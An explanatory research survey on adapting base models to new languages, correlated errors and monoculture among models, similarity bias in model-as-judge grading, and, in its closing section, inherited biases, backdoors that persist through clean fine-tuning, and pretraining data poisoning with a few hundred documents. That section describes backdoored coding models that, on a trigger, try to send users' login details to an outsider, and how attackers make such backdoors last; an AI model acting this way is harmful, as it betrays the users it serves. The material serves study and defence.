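Languages outside the training mixture gained almost nothing. In a later experiment with a small Qwen 3.5 model, the average score on five African languages missing from the mixture was 32.3 before training and 32.0 after. When Yu and colleagues expanded the mixture from 20 languages to 50, including these five, the average for the five rose to 48.6 and scores on the original 20 did not fall.

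The amount of available text is still a limit. Yu and colleagues found only 92 million tokens of Tswana, and repeated the scarcest texts up to five times. To cover more topics, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate English documents into 17 of the languages, so some of the adapted models' training text in African languages came from another company's model.

Training on translations can also make adaptation cheap. For *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) trained OLMo 2, an English-only model with public training data, on sentence pairs in English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia. This took 180 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips and cost under $12,000. OpenSeal matched or beat existing Southeast Asian models of similar size on translation and commonsense reasoning. In a trial with a smaller model, using sentence pairs instead of the same amount of ordinary text nearly doubled the score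 for translating out of English (24.1 against 12.5) but barely changed the reasoning score (44.1 against 43.3). Sentence pairs directly train a model to translate, so a firm that wants to sort complaints shouldn't expect the same gain.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is one of the best-documented public projects that adapt a foreign base model. Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it is one of two national models in a S$70 million programme. Tan also said that SEA-LION wasn't meant to compete with frontier models.

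The project has changed suppliers several times. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops it, built version 3 on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma (*SEA-LION*, 2025). TechNode reported in November 2025 that version 4 had moved to Alibaba's Qwen (*Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*), although Nguyen and colleagues note that version 4 also has a Gemma edition. By September 2026, version 4.8 used Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

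*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) details that last change. AI Singapore trained a 30-billion-weight model on 150 billion tokens in 114 hours and a 120-billion-weight model on 33.5 billion tokens in 187 hours, each using 32 H200 chips. At the price per chip-hour implied by OpenSeal's budget, this would have cost roughly $30,000 and $50,000, excluding the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. Computing for one version is a small part of a S$70 million programme, which also pays for research and training people.

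On AI Singapore's own set of tests, the larger model's average score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its Tamil score rose from 22 to 56 and its Burmese score from 5 to 31, while its Indonesian score, already strong, rose from 71 to 73. The smaller model was trained on more than four times as much text, but its Burmese score rose only from 3 to 11.

Switching to Nvidia's model also meant using its tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the pretrained weights tied to its vocabulary. AI Singapore concluded that more training data can't fully make up for an inefficient tokenizer.

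### Training from scratch

A country that trains its own base model can choose the vocabulary and the data from the start. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion weights. Nguyen and colleagues report that its developers mixed translated sentence pairs into the last of five pretraining stages. Training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, took about a thousand times as many chip-hours as the continued pretraining of the larger SEA-LION model.

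South Korea's programme began in mid-2025 with five companies: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were on its trending page at once in February 2026, which is a sign of interest but not of quality. Korea is better placed than most countries to attempt such a programme, because Korean makes up 0.84% of Common Crawl, thousands of times the share of Fijian, and the leading AI companies already put special effort into the language.

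Training a model from scratch wouldn't solve the shortage of text in a language like Tswana. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 160,000 times as much text as Yu and colleagues could find in Tswana, so a new model would still have to learn mostly from other languages. Trying to treat languages equally doesn't guarantee equal results either. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that TinyAya, a small model whose developers claim more even language support, still did much better in well-resourced languages.

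### The drift towards English labels

Most people who adapt models aren't trying to add languages. Laufer and colleagues studied family trees of models on Hugging Face and found that large base models tend to list many languages, while the models fine-tuned from them list one or a few, most often English. More than 75% of the models that list any language include English. Chinese comes second at 4.4%, and they found no similar drift towards it, despite the growing number of Chinese base models. They suggest that demand for English products is the main cause, and add that Hugging Face is an American company.

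These labels show what uploaders say a model is for. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen on English complaints may list only English because that is all they tested, and the model may still handle Thai as well as before. But some loss of ability is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11% of its English score in Yu and colleagues' experiment, even though the training mixture included English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* also found that models did worse on its language tests after instruction training than before, with greater losses in languages with fewer resources. Measuring how much the derivatives on Hugging Face have lost would require testing them against their parent models in the languages that were dropped from the labels.

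### Who makes the choices

Câmara argues that calling an adapted model "national" or "sovereign" is usually misleading, because the vocabulary, most of the knowledge and the licence come from the base model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the names of published derivatives to begin with "Llama". Câmara has an interest in this argument because he founded a Brazilian company that is developing a competing model, but SEA-LION's trouble with Nvidia's tokenizer supports it.

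His argument about knowledge is weaker. Light fine-tuning may add little, but continued pretraining raised Qwen 3 14B's score on general-knowledge questions in African languages from 39.7 to 52.2. AI Singapore's changes of supplier also show that a project can switch base models if it keeps its own data and tests and can pay to train again, though it then has to accept the next supplier's vocabulary.

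The outsiders who choose a model's languages aren't always big technology companies. AI Singapore included no Filipino text in the continued pretraining of SEA-LION v4.8. Yu and colleagues, who work mainly at Canadian universities, decided which African languages went into their first 20, and Wolof wasn't among them. But because the weights are open, a group with enough Wolof text can add the language itself. If the model were available only through an API, the group would have to persuade its owner to add it.

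## Do systems built on the same base model make the same mistakes?

Systems built on the same base model often fail on the same cases, but so do systems built on different ones. When two language models from different companies both get a question wrong, they frequently choose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement occurs because some questions are hard for every model. Researchers have not settled how much agreement remains after accounting for question difficulty, or how much of that remainder comes from sharing a base model.

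The answer matters most to people who need a second chance. Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but the second application is worth little if both employers screen applicants with the same model. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture: many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. (Attackers can exploit a shared weakness in much the same way, as the next section explains.)

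### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a simple model of hiring to show that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes badly wrong. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own manager's judgment or use an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

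Suppose there are three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cal is worth 0. The two managers make their mistakes independently:

| Ranking | Each manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal (correct) | 40% | 50% |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | 30% | 25% |
| Ana, Cal, Ben | 30% | 25% |

When both firms use the algorithm, Ben loses the job to Cal whenever the list puts Cal above him, which is 25% of the time. When both firms rely on their own managers, Ben loses out only if the first firm hires Ana (70%) and the second firm's manager prefers Cal to Ben (30%). That happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. If the first firm hires Ben by mistake, the second still hires Ana, so one manager's error can make up for the other's.

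The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms do:

| | Other firm uses its manager | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its manager | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 7.19 | 6.88 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But once both have switched, each averages 6.88 instead of 6.98.

The loss in this example is about 1.4%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which the firms' hires go from being worth more than their wages to being worth less. The loss appears only if the algorithm is slightly better than the managers, because a much better algorithm leaves both firms ahead. It also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings, and under one standard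 model of those errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. So firms can lose by sharing a better algorithm, but the theory doesn't imply that they usually lose much.

### People whom every employer rejects

Kleinberg and Raghavan total the value of the people hired, leaving out what happens to everyone else. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) focus on the applicants and argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anybody. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns may be foolish, but applicants have no general right to sensible hiring criteria, and the next employer will have different quirks.

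If one algorithm replaces thousands of managers, its quirks apply everywhere, and someone can lose access to a whole line of work for no good reason. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The algorithm may still pass the usual fairness tests, because they compare groups, such as men and women, and a system can treat groups alike while shutting out the same individuals every time. Different algorithms based on the same data can also have this effect.

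Peng and Garg (2023) point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that the number of jobs limits how many people can miss out. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and employers fill them all, 500 people end up without a job however many algorithms the employers use, but monoculture changes which people those are.

In Peng and Garg's model, every firm wants the most able applicants but sees only a score for each one, equal to the applicant's true ability plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score for an applicant, but otherwise each firm's score has its own error. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

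With a shared score, anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them, and so gets their first choice. With separate scores, people get offers only from the firms that happened to rate them highly, which may not be the firms they wanted. Applicants therefore do better on average when firms share a score. Sharing a score also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications.

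Firms and the strongest applicants both do worse under monoculture, where every firm uses the same score, because a single error can keep a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker one gets the job. When firms score applicants separately, an applicant needs only one high score, and a strong applicant is much more likely to get one than a weak applicant. If there are many firms and very large errors are rare, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants under separate scoring.

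Peng and Garg's reply works for jobs and university admissions because the number of places is roughly fixed. It doesn't apply to medicine, where the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so no other patient benefits if every diagnostic system misses the same tumour. Peng and Garg also say that their results don't address prejudice against a racial or social group, which a shared algorithm could spread to every employer.

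### A measure of outcome homogenization

Outcome homogenization is the tendency of the same people or cases to be failed by every system they meet, beyond what chance would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

The product on the right is the share that all the systems would fail if their errors were independent. A value of 1 means the systems fail together as often as they would by chance.

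Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject 0.8% of good applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 in 1,000. If they all use one model in the same way, they reject the same 20%, or 200 in 1,000, which is 25 times as many. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so checking the employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

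The ratio can rise as systems become more accurate, even though fewer people are shut out everywhere. If each of the three employers wrongly rejects only 5% of applicants, complete sharing gives a ratio of 5% / 0.0125% = 400. All three then wrongly reject the same 50 applicants in 1,000, a quarter as many as before.

### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems with more parts in common fail the same people more often. They first tested the effect of sharing training data. They trained three models on US census records, one each to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The models learned either from the same people's records or each from its own random sample of the same size.

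The two versions made errors at nearly the same rate, but the models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. The pattern also appeared in German credit records, though not in every setting. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals. On the census data, homogenization by race stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of it.

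*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of shared mistakes. Suppose that one good applicant in 1,000 has an unusual foreign qualification, and that a training set contains 1,000 past applicants. The chance that the set includes nobody with the qualification is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three employers train models on this set, there is a 37% chance that all three models have no evidence about such people, in which case all three may reject them. If each employer collects its own set, the chance that all three sets have the same gap is 0.37³, or about 5%.

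Retraining on the same data with different random starting weights sometimes corrects a mistake caused by chance during training, but it can't supply evidence that the data lack. Systems built on one base model also share its pretraining data, which are still a sample, though an enormous one.

The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some systems started from CLIP, and others used the same network design but were trained from scratch. The systems trained from scratch failed together more often, the opposite of what the team expected. The researchers suspect that these systems had learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining data kept the other systems from doing the same.

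The text experiments used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, adapted to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. They compared full fine-tuning with two lighter methods. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the base model's output without changing the model's weights, while BitFit changes only 0.08% of the weights.

Probing led to the most homogenization, as it did among the CLIP systems. But BitFit led to about as much as full fine-tuning, even though it leaves almost all of the base model unchanged. The proportion of weights that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. The probing results suggest that systems may inherit more of the same faults when developers don't change the base model. That would matter to the many firms that only write prompts, but Bommasani and colleagues didn't test prompting.

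The experiments also didn't test several systems that do the same job. The image systems detected different things in photos of celebrities, such as earrings and necklaces. The four text tasks used entirely different documents, so the experiments could compare only how the systems treated documents about men and about women. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens to an applicant whose CV passes through three screening tools built on the same model.

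### Failures shared by commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, did compare systems that do the same job. They used an audit of services that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies sold between 2020 and 2022. For each of three tasks, the audit covered three competing services. On all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent errors would predict. Four of the datasets show how much the size of the effect varies:

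| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three services | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+, emotions in faces | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI, positive or negative text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

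The last ratio is so large mainly because the services rarely made mistakes on FLUENT. DIGIT was worse for a customer, because all three services failed together on about one recording in eight.

Improvements to the services did little to help these customers. When one service improved, on average only about 10% of the improvement came from cases that both competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service began to correctly classify 78 WAIMAI texts that all three services had misclassified, but it also began to misclassify 78 others that its competitors already got wrong.

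Human experts also make mistakes on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous, and found that the dermatologists' mistakes coincided more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared mistakes did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing doctors with these models might therefore reduce shared mistakes overall while concentrating those that remain on patients with dark skin.

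Hard cases explain part of the pattern. On lesions that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models' errors looked independent. The services failed together more often on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly every labeller found clear. To reproduce the results with difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They couldn't check whether the competing services shared data or base models, because the companies disclosed too little.

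### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To remove this effect, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covers more than 350 models.

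On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different features of a pair raised this rate. The last row of the table combines their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average:

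| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face (349 models) | HELM (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same network design | +7.6 points | not known |
| Both models more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Among the mostly small, open-weight models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common origin mattered more than accuracy in whether two models made the same mistakes. On HELM, which includes many of the big companies' closed models, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. A firm that replaces one leading model with another company's equally good model may therefore gain less variety than it expects. Two companies can train separate models with the same network design, so the row for network design doesn't directly measure shared weights.

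Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, and both were wrong on 22% of questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between these two models. One would expect a match that close from two copies of the same model, and a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

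Similar results exist for predictions about real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

This figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines the error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had shared no information, because the outcome is the same for both. Spiro found no clear sign that people on Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

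### What happens to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlated errors could affect hiring. They had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, each applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, the same 75% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

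When firms used different models, they avoided most of the exclusion that a single shared model would cause, but far more remained than if their decisions had been independent. Exclusion was only slightly worse when every firm chose among one company's models, or among each company's latest models, than when firms chose models at random, so most of the benefit came from not all using the same model.

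The 20% figure doesn't measure wrongful rejection. Some of these CVs were poor fits for the job, so 20 careful recruiters would probably have rejected many of the same people, whereas random choice gives every CV the same chance.

In a further simulation, each firm had one vacancy and applicants could choose among their offers. The results supported Peng and Garg's predictions. When all firms used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, and the firms hired fewer of the people human raters had scored highest. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

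However, firms did best when they used the latest model from each company. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were also more accurate, which mattered more. An employer who chooses a less accurate model just to differ from other employers may hire worse staff.

### Models that judge other models

Many developers now use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. O'Neill and colleagues used automatic evaluators to grade training examples in this way, as described in the section on adaptation. The method is less reliable when the two models make the same mistakes, because a grader that would give the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct.

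Suppose a judge model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and grades a second model by checking whether their answers match. The second model gets 70 right. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the judge marks 5 of those 15 as correct and gives a score of 65 + 5 = 70, which happens to be the second model's true score. At HELM's average match rate of 60%, the judge marks 9 as correct and the score is 74. At the two Llama models' rate of 97%, the score is almost 80.

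When Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers as the key for grading other models, each leading model overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated its own company's models by more. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever its own answer was mistaken.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 9 models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured the similarity of each judge and model with a version of this formula:

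similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If two models with that accuracy are right or wrong together 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

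All nine language models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%, so a team that relied on this judge would have picked the worse model.

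A panel of judges improves on a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always err together. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, panels of the best models will become less useful just as people find it harder to check the models' work themselves.

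Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before fine-tuning. A firm that distils one model into a similar one may therefore gain less than it would with an equally accurate but less similar teacher.

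### How much agreement is too much?

Most of these comparisons rely on a baseline that treats all questions as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on that choice. Garg and Raghavan had helped make the case that the paper tests, Garg through the study of correlated errors and Raghavan through the hiring model.

Suppose three systems share no data, weights or methods, and each fails on 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, each system has an error rate of 30%, so the expected rate of joint failure under the homogenization measure is 0.3³ = 2.7%. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0.05³ + 0.5 × 0.55³ = 8.3%. Differences in case difficulty alone therefore produce a ratio of 3.1, not far below the ratios for FER+ and DIGIT.

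Jo and colleagues corrected for difficulty with item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues applied the formula to each answer option separately, so that a wrong option that tempts every model also counts as difficult. They then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than these probabilities predicted.

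Most of the excess agreement disappeared on both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they agreed a little less than expected.

This would be good news if the estimates of difficulty were independent of the models, but they are calculated from the same answers. If every model on a leaderboard misread one kind of legal question because all of them had learned from the same faulty textbook, the formula would rate those questions as hard, and the results would not show the shared mistake. Jo and colleagues found signs of this problem when they analysed OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed to have almost no excess agreement until the team added other companies' models, whose different answers showed that some of the "hard" questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's.

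They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as innocent, and can't determine this from the data.

Jo and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the models in HELM are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers a wider range of developers and gives a clearer answer. Its models fall into two clusters, which correspond much better to model family and developer than to accuracy or particular subjects. Some of the agreement among these models seems to come from their common origins.

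Goel and colleagues examined whether question difficulty explained why better models make more similar mistakes. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and reported that difficulty wasn't an important confounder. Jo and colleagues examined how much of the overall agreement could be explained by difficulty. These findings are compatible because hard questions could account for much of the agreement without explaining why it rises as models improve.

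The choice of baseline makes no difference to a person whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues kept independence as their baseline partly for this reason, and partly because difficulty depends on who is doing the task. For example, they had no trouble labelling the faces that all three services got wrong. But the cause of shared failures matters to anyone who hopes to reduce them by using more varied models, because variety won't help with a case that is hard for every available model.

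### Shared weights, shared data or rising accuracy

Even models that share nothing can become more alike as they improve. Easy mistakes disappear first, and the remaining ones come from ambiguous questions and wrong answers that are nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may be more likely to choose such answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will also count as making the same mistake. Switching to another company's model won't remove these errors.

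Separately trained models could also make the same mistakes, since most developers train on much of the same public web. The evidence for this is indirect, because Bommasani and colleagues' controlled comparison used small models and tables of personal records, and nobody outside the companies can compare the full training data of the leading language models. A student model can also pick up its teacher's mistakes through distillation, without sharing any of its weights.

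Isolating the effect of a shared base model is harder still, because every system built on it also inherits its pretraining data. None of the experiments described here ran a clean test, which would take several equally accurate base models and adapt each one several times to the same task, with separate training examples each time. In such a test, if systems built on the same base failed on the same inputs more often than systems built on different bases, accuracy and task difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

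How sharing a model affects a customer of the complaint-sorting firms probably depends on how each firm uses it. If ten firms send similar prompts to the same Qwen model and one misfiles a complaint, most of the others probably will too. If each firm has fine-tuned Qwen on thousands of its own complaints, their mistakes may differ more, but Bommasani and colleagues' results are too mixed to predict reliably by how much.

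## Can a flaw or a planted behaviour in a base model reach the systems built on it?

Flaws and planted behaviours in a base model can survive fine-tuning and reach the systems built on it. Fine-tuning often weakens and sometimes removes them. In one experiment, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of a planted behaviour from 100% to 20%, and further training did not reduce it further.

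A system built on a base model starts with that model's weights, so it keeps any flaw or planted behaviour that later training doesn't change. Flaws can also spread between models that share no weights, through shared training data or distillation.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not directly correct a flaw that none of its examples involve. For instance, training a model on thousands of labelled complaints would do little to stop it from preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

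In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) traced the source of 32 cognitive biases in language models, including the framing effect. Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, had developed different biases after fine-tuning on different instruction data. The researchers fine-tuned each base model three times on each dataset. The resulting patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

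The experiment shows that the choice of base model had a lasting effect, but it can't show that the pretraining data caused the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through each stage of its training. They gave it 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. The fine-tuned model answered "monarch" all 30 times they asked for a random popular butterfly, and it still did so 93% of the time when the question came up in everyday situations, such as decorating a birthday invitation. They call this a deep bias. The model also answered 42 in 73% of its responses to a request for a random number, but they call this a shallow bias because the share fell to 13% when the situation changed.

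Deep biases affected 9.8% of the requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. So most of the stable preferences were already present after pretraining. Extra fine-tuning to make the answers more varied reduced deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3, though there was also less deep bias to remove.

The evidence that models inherit social biases is less consistent than the evidence that they inherit a harmless preference for monarch butterflies. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), earlier researchers found little sign that fine-tuned models inherit social biases from their base models, but the paper's own experiments found that biases do carry over when developers adapt a model by prompting. This is plausible because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

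Two other studies support the view that fine-tuning can override the base model. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that versions of CLIP, an image and text model, that did comparatively well for one demographic group didn't always do so after adaptation. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found that some Bengali datasets produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever base model the researchers fine-tuned. A firm that fine-tunes a model therefore can't judge the finished system's biases from tests of the base model. A firm that only writes prompts has more reason to worry about inheriting the base model's biases.

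### Backdoors after clean fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker could add one to an open-weight model before publishing it. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, the data won't contain the trigger, so no training example penalises the planted behaviour. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to alter the weights it depends on.

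Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on three coding models. When the trigger appeared in a piece of code, the models tried to send the user's login details to an outsider. The researchers then played the part of an unsuspecting developer, first fine-tuning the models on examples of good coding work and then applying reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked:

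| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the planted behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for solving coding tasks that never triggered the behaviour, so there was no obvious reason for it to remove the behaviour. In a second version of the test, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 trials, so the rise could be due to chance.

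Backdoors tended to survive fine-tuning better if the model had learned them strongly and if the adjustments for ordinary work didn't counteract them. An attacker who prepares for fine-tuning can make a backdoor much more likely to survive. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before handing over the 7-billion-weight model, it still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%.

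Clean fine-tuning therefore protects somewhat against a careless attacker but not a determined one. The developer would also be unlikely to notice the problem. After reinforcement learning, none of Zhan and colleagues' models showed the planted behaviour in 100 trials without the trigger.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without having access to it, because developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web. Anyone can publish text there that is written to teach a model bad behaviour, which is called data poisoning. Several companies may collect the same page, so one attack could affect base models that share no weights.

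Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every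 model size.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success on Llama.

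More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, so 250 documents may not be enough for those.

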